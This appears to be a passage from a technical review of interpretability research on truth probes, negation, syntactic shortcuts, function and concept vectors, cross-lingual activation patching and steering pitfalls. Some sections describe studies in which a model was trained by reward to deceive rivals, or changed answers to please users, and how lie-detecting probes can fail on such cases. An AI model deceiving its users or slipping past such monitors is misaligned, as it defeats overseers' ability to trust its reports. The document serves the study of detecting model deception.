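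She concludes that the direction is tied to the surface phrasing of the questions. But in four of the five models, it transferred almost perfectly to MMLU questions, which share hardly any phrasing with the originals. The readout worked on entirely new questions but failed on reworded old ones, which suggests that something else differed in the paraphrase test. The direction also distinguishes two models rather than two kinds of statement, so it isn't a truth probe. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contain.

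*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests models on benchmarks after replacing words with synonyms or rearranging sentences by grammatical rules, so that the sentences stay true under the same conditions. Probing activations on rewrites like these would be a cleaner test than probing them on text with typing errors.

### Why negation inverts truth probes

Negation was an early source of doubt about truth probes. As described earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes failed on negated facts. Their probes read three late layers of LLaMA-30B. Probes trained only on affirmative statements were 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the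 probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth.

Here is a simple example of what that could be. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product $tp$ is then 1 if the two things named belong together and −1 if they don't.

| Statement | $t$ | $p$ | $tp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in Rome. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
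| The Colosseum is in Paris. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The Colosseum is not in Paris. | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The Colosseum is not in Rome. | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the activation contains both properties, along perpendicular directions $g$ and $m$:

$$h = t\,g + tp\,m .$$

In affirmative statements $t$ and $tp$ are equal, so a difference of means fitted on them points along $g + m$. Its score on a negated statement is

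$$(g+m)\cdot(t\,g - t\,m) = t\left(\|g\|^2 - \|m\|^2\right).$$

The probe ranks false negated statements above true ones if the matching signal $m$ is stronger than the truth signal $g$, and ranks them no better than chance if the two signals are equally strong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all of these stages inside one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4. Its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, but by the middle layers it transferred well to them. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and after that the general direction explained more. The early probes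 separate true affirmative sentences from false ones, which they could do by capturing whether the city and country match. The paper describes them as capturing sentence polarity, but polarity is the same in every affirmative sentence.

Bao and colleagues argue that the failure comes from the model rather than the probing method. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. This pattern suggests an effect of capability, though the choice of layer may also have affected the result for Llama-3.1-8B. Bao and colleagues read layer 12 of that model, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, and a deeper layer might have given more than four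 successes. Layer choice is less likely to explain the 2023 failure than the older model is, because Levinstein and Herrmann read late layers.

When Haller and colleagues fitted new probes on negated statements, the AUROC was the same as before. Probes can therefore recover information about truth from both the original and the negated statements, and the dispute is only about whether a single probe works for both.

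### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The negation problem arises because two interpretations of what a probe detects give identical labels on every text used to fit it. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing" and shows how easily researchers can mistake it for a loss of information. In the secret-bit game described earlier, a model should tell an ally the truth and deceive a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. A truth probe fitted on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, measured at the last layer and averaged over three training runs.

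A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The true bit and the expected answer are the same in conversations with allies and opposite in those with rivals. The first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for truth with rivals is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer.

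The second probe can't be computing truth from the expected answer and the speaker's role alone. Coded as 1 and −1, truth is the product of those two, and no weighted sum of two such numbers reproduces their product. The activations must therefore contain something beyond the two separate values. That extra information could be just a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. But in the version where the model has to infer the bit, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying, although this model deceived only some of the rivals.

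The successful probe had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Aliasing also doesn't always invert the probe. In Mistral-7B, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe fitted on allies scored 0.969. When the fitting data are ambiguous, a probe can come out right by luck, and a researcher can't tell from those data that this has happened.

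Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B using more varied statements. Probes for the truth of definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, fiction and ethical statements transferred well to one another. The probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user, or when it was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against expectations. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

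They infer that a general truth direction exists and that ordinary fitting failed to find it. But a probe fitted on every domain can also be a sum of separate readouts, as in the two-axis model, so the inference has to be tested on a kind of lie left out of the fitting data.

A truth probe might be detecting something other than truth, so researchers should list the alternatives and include cases where each one conflicts with truth, in both the fitting and test data.

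| Rival reading | Where it agrees with truth | Cases that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The things named belong together | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
| This is the answer the prompt calls for | Requests for honest answers | Instructions to answer falsely |
| The statement sounds familiar | Famous facts and random falsehoods | Popular misconceptions and obscure facts |

The last row may bear on Haller and colleagues' results. If their probes partly detect familiarity, typing errors and odd word order would lower the AUROC by making true and false statements equally strange, even if the model's representation of truth stayed intact. One of their datasets, TruthfulQA, is built around popular misconceptions, so familiarity should help much less there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope for TruthfulQA was about the same as for True-False, which is some evidence against this explanation.

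The rule protects only against rivals that somebody has thought of. It also requires labelled examples of disagreement, which a researcher trying to detect a model's first lie won't have.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Word order can be an alternative explanation for an apparent concept, because some subjects favour certain sentence patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn such links. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, so "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts and gave each relation, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own pattern. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, the model had to name the country that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental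 association with".

They then presented the facts in the relation's own pattern and in one borrowed from another subject. For each pattern, they used the exact wording, synonyms, antonyms, random words of the right parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different structure. The table shows accuracy with the relation's own pattern first, then with the borrowed one.

| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
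|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

Replacing words with antonyms hardly lowered accuracy as long as the syntactic pattern stayed the same, but using a borrowed pattern roughly halved it. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. Their introduction gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but scores for random words were low, so the pattern alone was seldom enough to produce the expected answer.

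Little in the training data discouraged this behavior. Because the wording was vague, the pattern was the main clue to which relation a sentence was about. If the genre pattern is used to ask what Paris has "an established relationship with", nothing in the question indicates that the researchers want a country. Every training sentence also affirmed an association, so no example showed that an antonym should change the answer. Pattern and relation always coincided, which is another case of aliasing, this time in the model's own training. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link and that making them larger doesn't prevent it.

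Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained themselves, using tasks from a public instruction dataset. When they put synonyms into prompts for classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in its familiar patterns and 0.48 in others, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But they counted a pattern as familiar for an item if the model had classified that item correctly with the exact wording. Swapping in a synonym usually doesn't change whether a prompt works, so any stable sensitivity to wording would produce this gap, whether or not it had to do with subjects. Some of the scores also seem to rest on very few cases, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's scores for familiar patterns are multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained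 on this dataset.

They measured only answers, so it is still unknown whether the link also distorts readouts from activations. It could, because geographical facts often follow the pattern "X is in Y", and a readout for landmarks fitted on such sentences may respond to the pattern. Shuffling the words would remove the pattern, but often the meaning too. A better test varies the pattern and the landmark independently, by adding sentences like "The flour is in the bowl", which has the pattern but no landmark, and "Tourists photographed the Colosseum", which mentions a landmark in a different pattern.

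## Testing whether the stable part drives behaviour

Most of the experiments so far measured either a model's answers or its activations. To learn whether the part of an activation that survives a change of format also produces the answers, researchers have to alter that part and see what the model does.

Being stable and affecting behaviour are separate properties. Suppose two attention heads respond to prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. Let $a = (a_1, a_2, a_3)$ be the sum of their outputs along three axes, and let the score of the right answer be $0.05a_1 + a_2 + a_3$.

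| | Open-ended prompt | Multiple-choice prompt | Cosine between formats | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head S | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Head D | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Head S is perfectly stable across the two formats but has almost no effect on the model's behaviour, because the later layers barely respond to its axis. Head D has twenty times the effect, although its outputs in the two formats are at right angles. Heads like D are to be expected, because the steps closest to the answer have to depend on the format. For example, when a prompt asks for the opposite of "salty", the answer is "sweet" if the prompt is open-ended but might be "(b)" if it is multiple-choice.

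### Choosing heads by effect and by similarity

Opiełka and colleagues looked for both kinds of head in two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B). They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translations, categories (apple, fruit), causes (rain, wet), past tenses and plurals. Each prompt contained a few worked examples of one relation, followed by a new word to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

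They ranked every attention head twice. The first ranking used representational similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs group prompts by relation regardless of format. The second used each head's causal effect. To measure this effect, they altered the worked examples so that the prompt no longer showed the relation, as in "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer, "dirty", rose.

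A function vector, which comes from earlier work on how models learn a task from examples, is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects. Opiełka and colleagues instead sum the outputs of the most format-independent heads and call the result a concept vector. The table shows how many heads rank near the top on both measures. The last column gives the number that two random sets of 100 heads would share.

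| Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

No model has a head that ranks in the top five for both stability and causal influence. Random choices would usually give the same result, so this shows that the two criteria pick out different heads, but not that stable heads tend to lack influence. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three times the chance level or more. Some of this excess is expected because stable heads and influential heads are most common in the same layers. The lower part of the causal ranking also means little, because most heads have almost no measurable effect.

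In the 70B Llama, function vectors from prompts in the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, while those for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors instead grouped mainly by relation, though those from prompts in the same type of format still had a cosine of 0.55. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts called for a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers were not the reason for the grouping.

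We should expect concept vectors to look stable here, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the attention heads for their stability across these same formats and didn't hold out a format for testing.

### The "salty" experiment

To see what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of antonyms and two of translation into French, followed by a new word. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally translates it, assigning 49% probability to "sa", the start of French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector to the activation at the last token. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, for each source of the vector.

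| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The French function vector still produces opposites, but in French instead of English, since "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux". The multiple-choice function vector mostly makes the model start its answer with a bracket, as it would in a multiple-choice prompt. The concept vector favours "sweet" in all three cases.

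In all four models, changing the source format altered predictions less with concept vectors than with function vectors, and the difference was greater for multiple choice than for French. The pull towards French words was substantial only in the two larger models. Function vectors from Spanish prompts caused this pull almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so function vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language, with the test prompt determining which one.

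The prompt, not the concept vector, seems to determine the output language. In another version, the antonym examples were in Spanish and the competing examples translated Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

Concept vectors were more stable, but they generally steered less strongly than function vectors when the vector came from the same format as the test prompt. They also did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows.

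Two explanations have been proposed for how the concept heads and function heads are connected. The concept heads might recognise the relation and pass it to the function heads, which apply it. Or the concept heads might be part of a separate backup mechanism that the model rarely needs. Steering can't distinguish these explanations, but disabling the concept heads and checking whether the function heads' outputs change would help. Restoring all the concept heads together in a corrupted prompt would also be informative, because restoring them one at a time can miss an effect that needs several of them.

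Their earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), gives some support to the idea that concept heads recognise relations. They found that concept vectors could represent the right relation even on prompts that the model answered wrongly. A model may represent that a prompt calls for an opposite without being able to produce the opposite of that particular word. With this method, however, they found no representation of "previous" or "next" that stayed the same between familiar lists, such as weekdays, and arbitrary sequences of words or letters.

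### Can a format-bound vector contain a shared concept?

Opiełka and colleagues infer from the right angles between function vectors that these vectors have no linear code for a relation that works across formats, but the angles don't establish this. In the following example, the space has one axis for each relation and one for each format, and each vector's format component is three times as large as its relation component.

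| | Antonym | Synonym | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Synonym, open-ended | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The two antonym vectors have a cosine of only 1/10, while the two open-ended vectors have a cosine of 9/10. This is close to what Opiełka and colleagues measured, yet the antonym relation is on the same axis in both formats. Subtracting each format's average over the relations would reveal this. With antonyms and synonyms in both formats, the subtraction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) for antonyms in either format.

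The same example could explain the bracket. Adding the multiple-choice vector at ten times its normal size adds 10 units of "antonym" and 30 units of "multiple choice", so the format outweighs the concept. Repeating the "salty" experiment after subtracting the format averages would show whether the remaining vector makes "sweet" more likely.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs across formats in the 70B Llama. Inserting a head's output from intact multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.23. Patching from French to English raised it by as much as 0.41. These results suggest that the formats share something, since outputs that are nearly perpendicular between formats can have some of the same effects.

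This check tested whether patching within one format had favoured format-specific heads. In all six combinations of source and target format, the five most effective heads included one to four of the original function heads and none of the concept heads. The evidence is weaker when the target is multiple choice, because the largest effects there were only 0.01 and 0.02, so the ranking could be mostly noise. When the target is open-ended, the result is good evidence that the concept heads have little effect on their own.

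Other work has found function vectors that transfer well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six models on 12 tasks with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with vectors taken from the template under test and from a different one.

| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.738 | 0.744 |
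| Plurals | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

The cosine between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variance once the task was known.

The two studies may disagree partly because Nadaf used no multiple-choice templates, so the changes of format were milder. Nadaf also computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. That probably removes much of the template's contribution, like subtracting the format averages in the example above.

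The tests were also easier in one respect, because every template names its task. "The opposite of X is" already specifies an antonym, so adding an antonym vector might only encourage the model to answer briefly and directly. Adding the vector for plurals to the antonym templates would be a useful control. If accuracy on antonyms rose about as much, the transfer would be little evidence that the antonym vector represents the relation.

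Nadaf's main finding is that a vector can steer a model even when the answer can't be read from its intermediate activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering named the right capital city for 88% of countries, while applying the unembedding to each layer's unsteered activations put the right token in the top ten for at most 5.6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a continuation of up to five tokens, whereas the readout was scored only on the next token. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered information about the answer in five of the ten most striking cases of this kind, including the capital-city task.

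### A concept averaged over languages

Copying whole activations between prompts gives stronger evidence, because it needs no artificially large vector. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues did this with noun meanings in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). In their example, Llama 2 7B translates "lemon" from French into Chinese in one prompt and "book" from German into Italian in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time.

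| Layer of the copy | What the model then produces |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the copy changes only the language, because by those layers the last position already holds the output language, but the noun has not yet arrived from its own position. To change only the noun, Dumas and colleagues copied the activations at the noun's last token, from a chosen layer through the final one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model usually produced "book" in Chinese.

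Both results could occur if the model had a separate representation of "book" in each language, along with a way of translating each into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one noun over five input languages. If the activation in language $i$ is a shared concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_i$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i ,$$

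which keeps the concept at full strength. If the languages had unrelated codes, the average would be a mixture that a translation mechanism for one pair of languages should handle badly.

The averaged activation worked better than one from a single language, and it also did so in the other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different prompts with the languages held fixed did not help, so the gain doesn't come only from averaging out noise. A likely reason is that words are ambiguous in different ways across languages. French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, but its German and Spanish translations don't share that ambiguity, so an average over languages favours the intended meaning.

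The main experiment used inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the model had to answer in Chinese. A fifth of the average therefore came from prompts that contained the answer, which weakens the experiment. Leaving out the Chinese prompts would show how much this mattered.

Another experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem. The model wrote English definitions from activations averaged over definition prompts in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. These were about as close to reference definitions as the ones it wrote normally, but the comparison used sentence embeddings, which can miss reversals of meaning.

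An average could also work without the languages sharing one direction, because a later layer could add up a separate axis for each language, as the probe fitted on both formats does in the two-axis model. Researchers could check by subtracting the activation for "lemon" from the activation for "book" in each language. The differences should be nearly parallel if the languages share a direction and perpendicular if each has its own axis.

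### Code, mathematics and drawings

A Python function and an English sentence that express the same thing have much less in common than sentences in two human languages. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as set intersection and causal chains, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They tested five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each concept, they averaged the last-token activations over all six forms, then found the ten directions along which these 18 averages varied most.

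Within these ten directions, activations grouped by concept, and in four of the five models the grouping by form almost vanished. When transferred between forms, linear probes identified the right concept 53% to 72% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Some texts made this easier by naming the concept. For instance, the Python version of the inference rule modus ponens is a function called `modus_ponens`.

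Yuan and Su also copied activations between forms of the same concept and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. The table gives the range across the five models.

| What they replaced | Tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| The ten concept directions | 90% to 96% |
| The ten directions with the most variance | 60% to 74% |
| The whole activation | 44% to 56% |

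They conclude that the concept directions are sufficient for reasoning across forms. But this score rewards an intervention for changing nothing, which is why the random directions come out on top. The result shows that the replacement does little damage, and it would look much the same if the model hardly used those directions. Copying from a different concept would be a better test, because the output should then change to suit the new concept. (Each of the five 95% intervals that the paper gives for the second row also lies entirely below the average it accompanies, so some of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.)

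Removing directions is more informative. Removing the ten concept directions shifted the predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 0.05 to 0.43. Removing only five directions that separate the forms shifted them by 0.70 to 2.02. As with the attention heads, the part that varies with format influenced the output more than the stable part did.

Yuan and Su emphasise that copying the whole activation from English into mathematics preserved 65% to 73% of the top tokens, compared with 16% to 22% from English into Python. They attribute this to a divide between stating a piece of reasoning and giving a procedure for it. A simpler explanation is that the text after a finished sentence tends to differ from the text after a finished function. Copying the activation at the last token in a late layer largely replaces the model's next-token prediction,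 so the score partly measures how similar those continuations are.

Features shared between text and drawings are more surprising, because the drawings contain no words for what they show. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes SAE features in Claude models that are active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of an ASCII art face (one made of keyboard characters), and on the circles that represent eyes in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. The SVG files contained no comments or labels, and changing a circle's colour or radius had little effect on the features' activity.

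The order of the code mattered more. In a simple SVG face, the circles activated the eye feature only if the face came first, since a model that reads from left to right can't use context that comes later. The loss of activity may also be partly correct, because SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones, and an eye placed before a filled yellow face would be hidden. Reordering the lines of a drawing can therefore change the image.

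Anthropic also tested whether such features affect what a model draws. Researchers gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. When they applied a negative push to a feature for saying "smile", the model drew a frown. With about half that push, it drew a straight mouth. Pushing the same feature negative also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. The researchers had found these features by their activity on plain sentences, so a feature identified in one format changed the output in two others.

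Features that promote a word in the output were better for steering than features that respond to it in the input. This resembles the difference between function heads and concept heads. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and gives selected examples without success rates or a comparison with random features.

### Routes the model does not normally use

These interventions show that a model responds to a change in its activations. They don't always show that it uses the same part of the activation when nobody interferes. Let $\Delta$ be the change in an activation when the input changes from one concept to another, and let $w$ be the direction in which the output is most sensitive at that point. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the output by about $w \cdot \Delta$. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes it by about

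$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v),$$

which doesn't contain $\Delta$ at all. A vector can therefore steer the model along a direction that the concept never normally affects.

Copying only one direction from another prompt can also mislead, although it seems safer because it uses values the model really computed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that combines two parts. One changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but doesn't change with the input. Copying along the combined direction activates a dormant pathway. All the study's tests used sentences with new names and templates, so success on a new template does not rule the problem out.

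*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example in which copying an activation along one direction has an effect, even though copying the whole activation has none. The activation has two numbers, $\Delta$ is the change in them between inputs, and $w$ is how strongly the output depends on each. Copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 has an effect of about $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. Let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$. Copying the whole activation has no effect, because only the first number changes and the output depends only on the second. Copying along the diagonal $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of 1/2, because it adds half of the first number's change to the second.

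When researchers train a direction to have a large effect, copying it often has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a small Qwen model reads a film review and chooses between "great" and "terrible". At the review's verb in layer 10, copying the whole activation had 9% of the effect of switching the entire review, while copying a learned direction had 86%. Across six small models, copying the learned direction had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead.

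Holding the model's attention weights fixed also removed more than half of the excess. The learned directions had often worked by making later positions attend more to the edited one. At 4,300 places where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, the learned direction still changed the output, though usually only slightly. Such cases are still disputed, and according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, other researchers reject the view that the pathways are dormant.

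Concept vectors avoid part of this problem, because the heads write them and nobody trained them to have an effect. But Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength that steered best on antonym prompts, which was 10 times the normal size in three models and 15 times in the fourth. The "salty" experiment shows that the model can respond to an amplified concept vector. Patching single heads at their normal strength gave little sign that the model relies on it. Dumas and colleagues' evidence is stronger in this respect because they used activations of ordinary size.

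A vector can also raise accuracy while performing the wrong task. *The imposters among us*, a blog post on function vectors, used Llama-3.2-3B and prompts that shift a month forward by a fixed number, so that a shift of three turns March into June. When the examples in the prompts covered only September to December, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 0.08 to 0.26. They were nearly identical when extracted from separate halves of the prompts. Yet 95% of the outputs were the month before or after the one in the prompt.

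The average over all 12 shifts had hidden this. A vector that succeeded only on shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which neighbouring months are right or nearly right, would score 0.25. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording which answers the vector produces, as Opiełka and colleagues did with their lists of tokens.

Comparing steering vectors with SAE features has not resolved what the vectors represent. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in a Gemma 2 model and looked for the matching SAE feature among the 20 strongest in each vector. At most 0.4% of the searches succeeded, whatever the method or layer. The vectors may work without representing the concepts as the model does, but the SAE may also lack a good feature for a concept, or may work poorly on vectors unlike its training data.

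The earlier experiments that removed recovered words or disabled script-invariant units had an advantage, because removal doesn't introduce a signal that was absent. Copying can be more informative if the concept and the format change together. Suppose a researcher thinks a component represents landmarks in both prose and forms. The source prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the target is a form in capitals with the fields "LANDMARK: EIFFEL TOWER" and "CITY:". Without intervention, the model completes the form with "PARIS". The researcher copies the component, at its normal strength, from the prose prompt into the form.

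| Output in the form | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| ROME | The component carries the landmark and leaves the format to the prompt |
| Rome | It carries the landmark together with the format of its source |
| Paris | It carries the format but not the landmark |
| PARIS | It is not sufficient to change the answer here |

The researcher should also copy the whole activation at the same place. If the model still outputs "PARIS" after that, but outputs "ROME" when only the component is copied, the component probably changed the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.
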